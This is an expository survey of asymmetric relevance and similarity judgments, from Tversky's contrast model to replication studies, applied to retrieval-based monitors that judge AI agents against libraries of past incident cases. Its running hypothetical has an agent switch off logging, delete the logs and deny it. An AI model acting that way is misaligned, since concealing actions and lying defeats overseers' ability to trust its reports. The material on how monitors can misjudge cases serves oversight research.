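# Asymmetric relevance judgments in AI systems and what they mean for oversight that retrieves past cases

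## Relevance, similarity and oversight that looks up past cases

Relevance is how much one item bears on a question, decision or case that another item presents. People and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) constantly judge relevance, and either may judge A relevant to B without judging B equally relevant to A. This asymmetry matters for supervising AI agents, which are language models that take actions on a computer, because some supervising systems reach their verdicts by looking up past cases and need a way to decide which ones are relevant to the new case.

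Take an invented pair of documents. An archive holds an incident report about an agent that switched off logging on a server, deleted the existing logs and then denied it. A new transcript arrives, in which an agent deletes logs to free disk space. Is the report relevant to the transcript? Plausibly, yes. A reviewer learns from it that log deletion can be part of a cover-up, and learns what to check: whether the disk was really full, whether logging stayed on, whether the agent told its user the truth afterwards. Now ask whether the transcript is relevant to the report. Someone reopening the old incident gets almost nothing from it, since a later disk clean-up by another agent has no bearing on what the first agent did or whether it lied. (The transcript might matter for some other question, such as how often log deletion is harmless. Relevance depends on the decision at hand as well as on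 the two texts.)

Similarity is how alike a judge, human or machine, finds two items. A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as "is the same length as" does. Similarity at least looks symmetric, but relevance doesn't, and its usual formal definition gives no reason to expect it to be. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, write binary relevance as a function $\mathcal{B}(q,d)$ that takes a query and a document and returns 1 if the document satisfies the need behind the query, and 0 otherwise. The two inputs have different roles, since the document is judged against the need behind the query. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) puts textual similarity among the tasks where swapping the inputs must leave the score unchanged, and search among those where it need not.

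In web search, few people would mistakenly swap the query and the document, because a query is a few words and a document is a page. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) describes this difference in form as the mark of search tasks whose roles are not interchangeable. In a library of past cases, the query and the stored item are both records of agent behaviour, so it is easy to assume that if two records are alike, each is relevant to the other.

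### From a library to a verdict

A monitor is a system that reads an AI system's actions or outputs and flags those that need attention. Retrieval-based oversight means judging an AI system's behaviour with the help of past cases, rules or incidents that a search fetches from a library. It has four stages: someone builds the library, a search picks out candidates, a judge decides whether and how a fetched case applies, and someone checks the judge.

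Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) give a recent working example in *Workerville*, a benchmark of how pressure from supervisors, peers and memory changes the safety of agents' behaviour. They built three libraries, with 241 cases for unauthorised disclosure, 238 for destructive operations and 477 for deficient work. Each entry contains the task, the relevant part of the agent's record, a safe or unsafe label, the evidence, and the reasoning of the humans who settled the label.

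The search works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can compare texts by calculation. A trained model produces the lists, and texts with related meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists $\mathbf{e}(q)$ and $\mathbf{e}(h)$ point the same way:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,h)=\frac{\mathbf{e}(q)\cdot \mathbf{e}(h)}{\lVert \mathbf{e}(q)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{e}(h)\rVert}$$

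The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 in either order. So the cosine of two fixed embeddings cannot show that the report is more relevant to the transcript than the transcript is to the report. In *Workerville*, Luo and colleagues fetch the three stored cases with the highest cosine.

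Even a symmetric formula can produce scores that depend on direction if its inputs are prepared differently. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) compares a source text with a target after deleting the vocabulary that the source shares with a second source. Swapping the two sources generally changes the score, even though the cosine function is symmetric. An oversight system could unintentionally produce the same kind of effect if it condensed new transcripts one way and archived reports another.

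*Workerville* took its general method from *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which has a more elaborate search. *AgentAuditor* uses a language model to extract the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour from every record. The search first collects the records closest in overall content, then re-ranks them by a weighted sum of cosines on those three features. The log-deletion report would match the new transcript well on behaviour and less well on risk, so its place in the ranking would depend on the weights. The approach evidently helps with final verdicts, since *AgentAuditor* reached up to 96.1% accuracy on R-Judge, an existing test of safety evaluators. That figure is the share of correct safe or unsafe labels, and a judge can get the label right while misjudging which past cases mattered.

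A model judge, which is a language model prompted to score or classify other material, then gives the verdict. *Workerville*'s judges receive the new episode, a definition of the offence and the three fetched cases. They return a label, a rationale and a count of offending actions, but no score for how far each fetched case applies. If a judge determines whether the report is a precedent (a decided past case that supports or requires a decision in a new one) or only loosely similar, it does so while producing its label.

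In other designs, the match affects oversight more directly. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), each guard agent starts by looking up a similar case, and a high-risk match switches the guard to a more cautious mode. An innocent disk clean-up that matched the cover-up report would therefore get stricter treatment before anyone had checked whether the old case applied.

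The last stage is the check, which for *Workerville* means comparing the judges' labels with independent human ones. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety guard that comes closer to checking relevance itself. Once the correct verdict is known, a planning model can delete a stored entry that misled the guard or refine one that covers the right pattern.

### Three ways to swap two items

"Swapping the items" can mean at least three things, and studies often change more than one of them at once.

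| Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Is the report relevant to the transcript? | Is the transcript relevant to the report? |
| Order reversal | The same question, with the report first in the prompt | The same question, with the transcript first |
| Search reversal | The transcript is the query; does the search return the report? | The report is the query; does the search return the transcript? |

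Role reversal swaps which item has to be relevant, or similar, to the other. This changes the question, so a different answer may be correct. Order reversal changes which text comes first but not what the question means, so a different answer is a defect. Search reversal uses the stored item as the query and searches for the original query. It can give a different result even though cosine similarity is symmetric, because the report may be among the transcript's three nearest neighbours while three other items are nearer to the report than the transcript is.

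The closest published experiment to a role-reversal test shows how easily the effects of role and order can be confused. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) had eight models rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 0 to 20. In one wording, the models rated the degree to which one country "is similar to" the other, so swapping the names changed both their roles and their order. In another, they rated how similar one country "and" the other are, so swapping the names changed only their order, since both have the same grammatical role. Most settings showed no significant asymmetry, but the few that did included some with the "and" wording. With 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting, a few would reach significance by chance. Still, the result suggests that not every difference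 between the two versions should be attributed to roles.

The order of candidate documents alone can change which ones are kept. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, gave language models a query with a batch of candidate documents, had them score every document, and kept those above a cutoff. They then shuffled the batch without changing the query, the documents or the question. For five scorers of nearly equal ranking quality, the sets kept under different orders overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean no change. A case library that filtered its candidates this way could drop the log-deletion report because of its position in the batch.

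### The asymmetry score and its noise

The asymmetry score is the score for "A to B" minus the score for "B to A":

$$\Delta = s(A \to B) - s(B \to A)$$

If a judge rates the report's relevance to the transcript at 8 out of 10 and the transcript's relevance to the report at 3, then Δ is +5. If the ratings are 6 and 5, then Δ is +1, which might reflect a real difference between the two directions or just the variation in a judge's answers when it is asked the same question twice.

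Model judges are inconsistent across repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Suppose repeated ratings in either direction have a standard deviation of 1 point and runs are independent. If Δ is calculated from one rating in each direction, its standard deviation is √2, about 1.4, so a Δ of +1 is unremarkable. Averaging twenty ratings in each direction reduces that standard deviation to √(1/20 + 1/20), about 0.32, which puts the same +1 roughly three standard deviations from zero.

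However, an experimenter can nearly eliminate the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores to the temperature the experimenters had chosen. At temperature zero, repeated judgments barely differ, so any fixed quirk of the prompt will look like a reliable asymmetry.

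Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found high reliability combined with position bias among 21 model judges running at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability (agreement with itself on repeated runs) of 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested for it. It also had the worst position bias, with the answer in one position winning at a rate 0.192 away from an even split. Because a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run, comparing Δ with repeat-run variation is necessary but not sufficient. A fair measurement also requires prompting for each direction with the texts in both orders, which makes four prompts, and averaging over order before subtracting.

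The swap-inconsistency measure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) combines position bias with the model's randomness by design, so a high value could come from either or both. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025), by contrast, separates the variation in relevance judgments into sampling noise and the influence of the other documents in the prompt.

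Model judges are often miscalibrated about relevance. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) found some models too ready to call documents relevant and larger, newer ones too reluctant. If a judge scores a point too high in both directions, subtraction removes the error from Δ. But it doesn't remove a bias that depends on which text fills the document slot. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that model judges tend to give short passages lower scores even when the meaning is unchanged. An incident report may run to half a page and a transcript to forty, so part of Δ could come from the change in document length when their roles are reversed.

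### What a nonzero score might mean

One view is that comparison itself has a direction, so that a less prominent item (one that is less salient, familiar or rich in features) seems more like a prominent one than the other way round. Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found this effect when they asked people about pairs of countries. A rival view is that reversal effects come mostly from wording and order. A third view is that logic determines which relations can validly be reversed. For example, "A contradicts B" guarantees "B contradicts A", but "A implies B" does not guarantee "B implies A".

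The views differ on what should happen once an experimenter has controlled for wording and order. If comparison has a direction, an asymmetry should remain and depend on which item is more prominent. If wording and order cause the asymmetry, it should shrink towards the noise. Someone who holds the logical view would make no prediction about its size and would instead ask which relation is being judged. Suppose a judge rates the log-deletion report and the transcript 8 out of 10 in both directions. Someone who blames wording would find the equal scores reassuring, while someone who holds the logical view would suspect that the judge had confused relevance with similarity.

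Most of the available evidence concerns related judgments: similarity (as with the countries), the ranking of documents or answers, and contradiction. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that when models judged pairs of mathematical sentences in both directions, 49 contradictions, about a tenth of those tested, did not hold in reverse. These are errors because contradiction is symmetric, but the same rate of asymmetry in relevance judgments might not involve any error.

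A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that tests a working oversight system by asking whether a past case is relevant to a new one and then swapping the two cases. The search did not cover news or the wider web, and AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. Claims about relevance asymmetry in oversight are for now inferences from related evidence, and using a similarity result to predict Δ for relevance could give the wrong sign. If the cover-up report is the more prominent of the two cases, the directional view predicts that "the transcript is similar to the report" will score higher than "the report is similar to the transcript". For relevance, the higher score plausibly belongs to "the report is relevant to the transcript", where the prominent case comes first instead of second.

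## The view that comparison itself has a direction

In the 1970s most psychologists modelled objects as points in a space, with more similar objects closer together. Embeddings represent texts in much the same way. In such models, similarity must follow the rules of distance, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgments of similarity break those rules.

One rule, minimality, is that every object is at distance zero from itself, or δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0, where δ is the distance. Every object would then be equally similar to itself, yet people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as "the same" more reliably than others. The triangle inequality, δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c), implies that if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c can't be very far apart. Tversky's counterexample, adapted from William James, was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because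 they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because they were political allies, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He granted that such examples don't strictly refute the inequality.

He was blunter about symmetry, δ(a,b) = δ(b,a), which he called "apparently false". He began with evidence from ordinary speech. People say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. In "a is similar to b", a is the subject and b is the referent, and speakers tend to make the better-known or more typical item the referent. Swapping the two can change the meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, whereas "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have life histories.

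### The contrast model

Tversky replaced points with sets of features. A person who has to compare two countries draws up a short mental list for each (its politics, its location, its size and so on) from everything they know, and similarity depends on how well the lists match. If A is the set of features of a, and B the set of features of b, the contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

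Here A∩B is the set of features that a and b share, A−B is the set that only a has, and B−A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out. The prominence of object a is f(A), which Tversky called its salience, and it grows with intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and information content. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. θ sets how much the shared features raise the score, while α and β set how much the features unique to the subject and to the referent, respectively, lower it.

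Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity. He assumed that similarity depends only on the three sets, that it rises when shared features are added or unshared ones are removed, and that the joint effect of any two sets does not depend on the third. With two more technical conditions, these assumptions guarantee that some S and f satisfy the formula and reproduce the ordering. An experimenter can test the assumptions only together with a guess about what the features are.

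Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, while another 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. Simple counts of shared and unshared features had a multiple correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, which rose to 0.87 when he took into account how many people had mentioned each feature. This supports the idea that people judge similarity by matching features, but it isn't evidence about direction because he treated the task as symmetric.

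He also described a ratio model, which uses the same ingredients but keeps the score between 0 and 1:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}$$

### Which direction scores higher

Swapping a and b in the contrast model leaves the shared features alone and exchanges the weights on the unshared ones. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels the θ term, and the asymmetry score is

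$$\Delta=S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[\,f(B-A)-f(A-B)\,]$$

Now suppose that features add, meaning that f of two non-overlapping sets together is the sum of f for each. Then f(B) is f(A∩B) + f(B−A), and f(A) is f(A∩B) + f(A−B). The shared part cancels again when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\Delta=(\alpha-\beta)\,[\,f(B)-f(A)\,]$$

If α is greater than β, a is more similar to b than b is to a exactly when b is more prominent than a. The two similarities are equal if α equals β or if the items are equally prominent.

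According to Tversky's focusing hypothesis, α should be greater than β because people naturally attend to the subject of a comparison, so its features get more weight than the referent's. Tversky and Gati illustrate this with a toy train in *Studies of Similarity*. A real train has most of the toy's features, so the toy is quite similar to the real train. But the real train also has many features that the toy lacks, and these count heavily against the match when the real train is the subject.

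The disk clean-up transcript and the cover-up report can stand in for the two trains. Suppose a reader notices four features of the transcript (a) and ten of the report (b), that three are common to both, and that each feature counts as 1. Then one feature belongs only to the transcript and seven belong only to the report. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

- Transcript to report: 3 − (0.5 × 1) − (0.2 × 7) = 1.1
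- Report to transcript: 3 − (0.5 × 7) − (0.2 × 1) = −0.7

The asymmetry score, Δ, is 1.8, which matches (0.5 − 0.2) × (10 − 4). The minus sign on −0.7 means nothing in itself, because the scale has no natural zero. With the same weights, the ratio model gives 0.61 for the transcript to the report and 0.45 for the report to the transcript. In the contrast model, Δ doesn't depend on how much the items share. If the transcript and the report had only one feature in common and kept their totals of four and ten, both scores would fall but Δ would still be 1.8.

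Relevance may need different weights. With α = 1 and β = 0, the ratio model becomes f(A∩B)/f(A), the share of a's features that b also has. The report and the transcript share three features, which is 0.75 of the transcript's four and 0.30 of the report's ten. For someone deciding whether the old report covers the new case, 0.75 looks like the better number because it measures how much of the new case the report accounts for. But in "the report is relevant to the transcript" the grammatical subject is the report, so focusing on the subject would give 0.30. Anyone applying these models to relevance has to work out which item's features the task makes important, and they can't determine this from Tversky's experiments, which concern similarity.

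### Countries and figures

Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries, such as the USA and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. In each pair, they expected their Israeli student participants to find one country more prominent. They checked that expectation with a separate group before looking at similarity. This matters because a researcher who decides which item is prominent only after seeing the ratings can explain an asymmetry in either direction.

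Another group of 69 chose between two phrases for each pair. For all 21 pairs, most people preferred the phrase that put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. But this measures which sentence sounds better to people, and they could prefer one sentence even if they judged the similarity to be the same in both directions.

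The researchers also had two groups of 77 people rate the similarity of the same pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20. For example, one group rated how similar the USSR is to Poland, and the other rated how similar Poland is to the USSR. The prominent country came first in about half the pairs on each list. Ratings were higher on average when the prominent country was the referent (t(20) = 2.92, p < 0.01, with the 21 pairs as the units of analysis). The asymmetry also appeared when the data were analyzed by rater, with a mean asymmetry score of 0.42 points.

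The pairs varied a lot around the average. China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.13, and North Korea's similarity to China averaged a little over 14, as predicted. But at least four pairs differed in the opposite direction, including Japan and the Philippines, and West Germany and Austria. The design also changed role and order together, so it can't show which caused the effect.

In a repeat that asked for judgments of difference, two groups of 23 people gave higher ratings when the prominent country was the subject, by 0.63 points on average. This rules out the explanation that raters simply gave bigger numbers whenever the prominent country came second. The contrast model predicts this reversal, because the subject's unshared features lower similarity and raise difference.

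The result was similar for geometric figures. In eight pairs, one figure had a better form, and in another eight the figures were about equally good but one was more complex. Two groups of 66 people rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions swapped between groups. Ratings averaged 0.56 points higher when the more prominent figure was the referent.

There is also some independent evidence that the wording of a question changes how people weight features. Tversky and Gati asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and in the second group, 70% also chose the Germanys. If difference were the opposite of similarity, the two percentages would add up to about 100. Averaged over 20 such sets, the sum was 113.5. People seem to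 give shared features more weight when the question is about similarity, which makes it more plausible that they also shift weight between subject and referent.

### Letters and Morse code

Ratings depend on sentences, so Tversky looked for the same asymmetry in a task without sentences. He and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen. Each letter appeared for about a millisecond, the right-hand one 630 milliseconds after the left. The 32 participants pressed a key to indicate whether the letters were identical. One letter, the standard, stayed fixed for a block of ten trials, and participants knew in advance which it was. Tversky treated the standard as the referent and the other letter as the subject.

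Some letters contain others. For example, an E is an F with an extra stroke. In the 19 such pairs, Tversky treated the containing letter as the more prominent. Participants wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard was the containing letter and on 12.4% when it was the contained one (t(31) = 4.41, p < 0.001).

This is probably the best of these experiments for separating role from order. The standard appeared on the left, and therefore first, for half the participants and on the right for the rest, so an effect of position alone should largely average out. Asking only for "same" or "different" also prevents a habit of naming a favourite letter from affecting the answers. However, the result could have a cause other than focus on the subject. On a noisy screen, a viewer who expects an E but sees an F might assume that a stroke got lost, while a viewer who expects an F but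 sees an E has to explain an extra stroke.

The Morse code data came from a study by Ernst Rothkopf (1957), in which 598 people heard pairs of signals and judged whether the two were the same. Tversky reanalysed these data, along with data from a similar study of three-tone signals by Myron Wish (1967), counting longer signals as more prominent.

| Comparisons | More "same" answers with the shorter signal first | More with the longer signal first | Ties | Average difference (percentage points) |
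|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse signals of different length (555) | 336 | 181 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Morse signals where one contains the other (195) | 128 | 55 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Three-tone signals of different length (386) | 241 | 117 | 28 | 5.9 |

These order effects are large and consistent, but they don't test the focusing hypothesis independently. Neither study had a standard or a grammatical subject. Tversky acknowledged that he inferred the first signal acts as the subject because that assignment makes the results fit the hypothesis. If listeners had answered "same" more often with the longer signal first, he could have inferred the opposite.

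Tversky saw a related pattern when people are given one item and must name or choose the item most similar to it. "Leopard" brings "tiger" to mind more often than "tiger" brings "leopard". The usual explanation was that "tiger" is a more common word and so comes to mind more easily. Tversky accepted that this plays a part, but thought it a weaker explanation when people choose from a fixed set. They did so in an experiment by Wendell Garner, and usually matched "bad" dot patterns to "good" ones rather than the reverse.

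### Reference points

Eleanor Rosch (1975) found a similar asymmetry while studying categories. She proposed that people organise categories around prototypes, such as a pure red or a round number, and use these as reference points for everything else. As Tversky recounts her experiments, people filling in the blanks of a sentence such as "__ is virtually __" preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In another task, Rosch fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item at a distance that felt right. They placed 103 closer to a fixed 100 than 100 to a fixed 103. She found the same pattern for colours and line orientations.

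Rosch attributed this asymmetry to the special role of prototypes, and Tversky to relative prominence. The explanations differ for pairs that contain no prototype, such as two distorted versions of the same shape. Tversky's account still predicts an asymmetry for these pairs if one version is more prominent than the other. Tversky pointed out that the two accounts practically coincide if "prototypical" just means "more prototypical than the other item".

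Experiments that vary prominence directly give better evidence that it causes the asymmetry. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, Polk, Behensky and colleagues (2002) produced asymmetries just by showing one member of a pair more often than the other. People then rated the less frequent stimulus as more similar to the frequent one than the other way round. Since the stimuli were simple, the result is hard to attribute to what people already knew about them.

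Attention can apparently reverse the effect. *The Asymmetry Bias in Me, We–Others Distance Ratings* (Jarymowicz, Kamińska-Feldman and Szuster, 2016) reviews studies in which people estimated the distance between themselves and someone else, sometimes with both shown as labelled points on a drawing. People usually judged the other person to be closer to them than they were to the other person. When an experimenter drew their attention to the other person, the asymmetry reversed. Physical distance is symmetric, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The review reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how large these errors were.

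Prominence is harder to determine for simple stimuli that nobody has manipulated. Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*, note that earlier studies conflict. Rosch found that off-shades were judged more similar to pure colours than the reverse, whereas a later study of coloured faces implied the opposite. In their own experiments, 40 people compared nine colours shown one after the other. Order significantly affected judgments of 6 of the 36 pairs, or 2 after correction for the number of tests. Two formulas for a colour's salience each explained only about a quarter of the variation in asymmetry.

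In Tversky's theory, a feature also becomes more prominent when it helps to classify the items being compared. Being real doesn't help to classify actual animals, for example, but it does once the set includes a mermaid. He found that 49% of people chose Sweden as most similar to Austria when the alternatives were Hungary and Poland, but only 14% did when the alternatives were Hungary and Norway. *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model* (Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers have found this effect difficult to replicate. If the effect is real, the prominence of the cover-up report would depend partly on what else is in the library. Among hundreds of deletion cases, deleting logs would hardly stand out, but lying about it might.

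### Order effects in analogies

Past cases usually matter because of how their parts relate, as when an agent deletes logs *in order to* hide something. Human judgments about relations are therefore a closer parallel to case comparison than judgments about countries or colours. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested whether such judgments depend on which pair comes first. Participants thought about how one pair of words was related, then saw a second pair and rated how similar the two relationships were from 1 to 7. Each of 500 comparisons received about 50 ratings in each order.

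The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 25. Some differences were large. "Angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" scored 4.76 on average, and the reverse order scored 2.36. "Hairdresser : comb" followed by "pitcher : baseball" scored 6.10, and the reverse order scored 4.84.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. Someone who starts with "angry : smile" may think of reluctance, because anger puts people off smiling, much as exhaustion puts them off running. Someone who starts with "exhausted : run" may instead think of a cause, because running tires people out, but smiling doesn't make anyone angry. Tversky treats prominence as a property of whole items, whereas the order of the pairs affects which of several relations comes to mind, and it is not obvious that the better-known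 pair should always work better in second place.

A reviewer of agent behaviour could plausibly do the same. After reading the cover-up report, the reviewer might look for concealment in the new transcript. Starting with the transcript, they might see routine maintenance and then find little of it in the report. This extrapolates from word pairs, and order made no detectable difference in most of the 500 comparisons.

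The same study found violations of the triangle inequality. People thought "nurse : patient" was a good match for "mother : baby", and "mother : baby" a good match for "frog : tadpole", but "nurse : patient" a poor match for "frog : tadpole". Across twelve such triads, the good matches averaged about 5.4 out of 7 and the poor ones 2.99. The researchers also tried a standard method that represents a relation by subtracting one word's embedding from the other's, then compares relations by cosine similarity. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, this method can't reproduce the order effects, however good the embeddings are.

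### A geometric account of the same asymmetry

Accepting that comparison has a direction doesn't commit anyone to feature lists. Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood (2013), in *A quantum geometric model of similarity*, keep the geometry but borrow the mathematics of quantum probability, without assuming that the brain does any quantum computing. In their model a concept is a subspace, such as a line or a plane, and concepts that a person knows more about have more dimensions. The person's state of mind is an arrow ψ of length 1. To judge how similar a is to b, the model projects the arrow onto a's subspace and then projects the result onto b's. The similarity is the squared length of what remains:

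$$\operatorname{Sim}(a,b)=\lVert P_B P_A\,\psi\rVert^2$$

where P_A and P_B are the two projections. The order of projections matters. Suppose that Korea is a line, China is a plane, and the line rises at 30 degrees from the plane. Assume also that ψ initially favours neither, so that the first projection keeps the same length either way. If Korea comes first, the arrow ends up on Korea's line, and projecting it onto China's plane keeps cos²30°, or 75%, of its squared length. If China comes first, the arrow lands somewhere on the plane, and it may point well away from Korea. If it lands 60 degrees from the direction on the plane closest to Korea's line, the next projection keeps only 0.75 × cos²60°, about 19%. Korea is then more similar to China than China is to Korea.

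The model makes the same prediction as Tversky's, but it attributes the asymmetry to a sequence of thoughts instead of extra attention to the subject. The model also allows for other causes of asymmetry. When Epping and colleagues applied it to colours, they represented every colour as a line, since nobody knows more about one plain colour than another. Two lines give the same result in either order unless ψ starts closer to one of them, so they let the starting state depend partly on the previous trial. In that version, an asymmetry may reflect what the judge had just seen.

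### When the direction should disappear

The contrast model predicts that the asymmetry will vanish when someone asks how similar a and b are *to each other*, even if one item is far more prominent. Neither item is the subject of that question, so there is no reason to weight one item's features more heavily, and α should equal β. For Tversky and Gati, an asymmetry requires both a directional question and a difference in prominence. Neither publication reports an experiment that directly compares the directional and nondirectional wordings.

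Removing the subject from the sentence may not remove the effect of order. Chen and colleagues asked about the similarity of two relationships without making either one the subject, and order still mattered. The Morse listeners' task had no subject either. A defender of the focusing hypothesis can reasonably reply that people treat whatever comes first as the subject. A fair test therefore needs a neutral question and a layout in which neither item comes first. This is easy to arrange for two figures side by side but much harder for two long documents, which a person or a language model has to read one after the other.

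Tversky objected only to treating symmetry as a universal principle. He wrote that it seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Tversky and Gati found a mean difference of 0.42 on a 20-point scale and called their effects "relatively small". They compared symmetric models to a surveyor's use of flat geometry, which works well over short distances but is not evidence that the earth is flat. How well this comparison holds depends on how reliably the asymmetry appears, and Aguilar and Medin found it in similarity ratings only under quite restricted conditions.

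## The view that reversal effects are small and depend on the wording

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, wanted to know whether the asymmetry Tversky found in judgments of countries would survive in a list that mixed countries with animals, toys and tools. Tversky's raters had judged only countries, so they may have settled on a few features, such as size and location, and reused them for every pair. Aguilar and Medin's raters showed no asymmetry in either the mixed list or the countries-only list, so the study could not properly answer the question.

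### Aguilar and Medin's three experiments

Forty people judged 12 pairs of animals and 12 pairs of countries, choosing which animal was bigger or more ferocious and which country was larger or more populous. They agreed on most pairs, which gave a clear prediction that similarity ratings should be higher when the bigger, fiercer or more populous item is the referent. Another 84 people then answered "How similar is X to Y?" on a scale from 1 to 9.

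| Pairs | Prominent item as referent | Prominent item as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, separate list | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Animals, mixed list | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| Countries, separate list | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| Countries, mixed list | 5.48 | 5.52 |

Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's own list, and those showed no asymmetry either. In a follow-up, the researchers told people which feature to compare, for example by asking how similar North Korea is to China with respect to size. The ratings were again almost identical in both directions.

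Size and ferocity may be poor stand-ins for prominence, so the second experiment used the same measures as Tversky and Gati. Of 44 people, some picked the more prominent item in each of 30 pairs (brain and computer, surgeon and butcher, zebra and skunk) and the others chose which order sounded more natural in a comparison. The two measures often gave different results. For example, 86% called the US more prominent than England, but only 30% preferred the comparison with the US as the referent. This is a problem for the directional view, which can't predict anything until it is clear which item is more prominent.

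Another 261 students rated the similarity or difference of the same pairs, and some also listed the features that came to mind. Aguilar and Medin used the prominence measures together to predict how much each pair's ratings would differ between the two directions. The measures explained 3% to 4% of the variation for similarity and 7% to 14% for difference, and none of these results was statistically significant. Real asymmetries that point in different directions for different pairs could cancel out and leave an average near zero, but these results suggest that any such asymmetries had little to do with prominence.

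In the third experiment, each person rated both directions, one right after the other, for 12 pairs on which the prominence measures agreed. This time the similarity ratings were asymmetric, averaging 4.22 when the prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject (p < 0.05), and 9 of the 12 pairs fit the prediction. Difference ratings showed the opposite pattern (5.66 and 5.84, respectively), as the contrast model predicts.

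If people rate how similar a skunk is to a zebra and are then asked how similar a zebra is to a skunk, they might reasonably assume the experimenter wants a different number. That would explain why the ratings differed, but not why they differed in the predicted direction.

One recent study, by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal in 1996, had found small but reliable asymmetries using countries that varied in familiarity. Aguilar and Medin repeated that experiment with the same countries and similar numbers of people. They found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, in the predicted direction but not reliable, and wrote that they had no idea why.

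### The Many Labs 2 replication

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) was a much larger test. It repeated 28 published psychology findings, including the country study by Tversky and Gati, across 125 samples of people, following plans that reviewers had approved in advance.

For this study, 3,549 people rated the similarity of the 21 pairs. As in 1978, there were two versions of the list, with the countries in each pair swapped. Klein and colleagues calculated an asymmetry score for each person: the average rating when the prominent country came second, minus the average when it came first. The standardised effect, d, was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. (Here d is the mean score divided by its standard deviation.)

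Klein and colleagues also repeated the original analysis by pairs. Ratings averaged 9.42 when the less prominent country came first and 9.43 when the more prominent one did, giving a d of −0.04 with an interval from −0.35 to 0.26. Only this analysis ran opposite to the original, by a hundredth of a point, although Klein and colleagues describe the overall effect that way. Another 3,582 people rated differences and also showed no reliable asymmetry.

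The original effect was smaller than the replication report's figure of d = 0.48, which appears to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups. Dividing the original t of 2.99 by the square root of the number of raters (154), which matches how the replication's d works, gives 0.24. The top of the replication's interval is still only a sixth of that. Each site contributed about 60 or 70 raters, enough to detect an effect of 0.24 roughly half the time. No sample showed a significant effect in the original direction, and about 2% showed one in the opposite direction.

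The replication differed from the 1978 study in several ways. It ran online, whereas the original probably used paper, and participants completed it among unrelated tasks in random order. The raters came from many countries rather than from Israeli colleges. Klein and colleagues also updated the country names, changing Ceylon to Sri Lanka, West Germany to Germany and the USSR to Russia.

A defender of the directional view could partly attribute the small effect to the changes of raters and names. Comparing Germany with Austria is not quite the same as comparing West Germany with Austria, and a Polish student might well find Poland more prominent than Russia. But other pairs, such as the USA and Mexico, presumably have the same order of prominence for most people as in 1978. Reversals in some pairs would have to cancel the effect in the others almost exactly to produce a d of 0.01.

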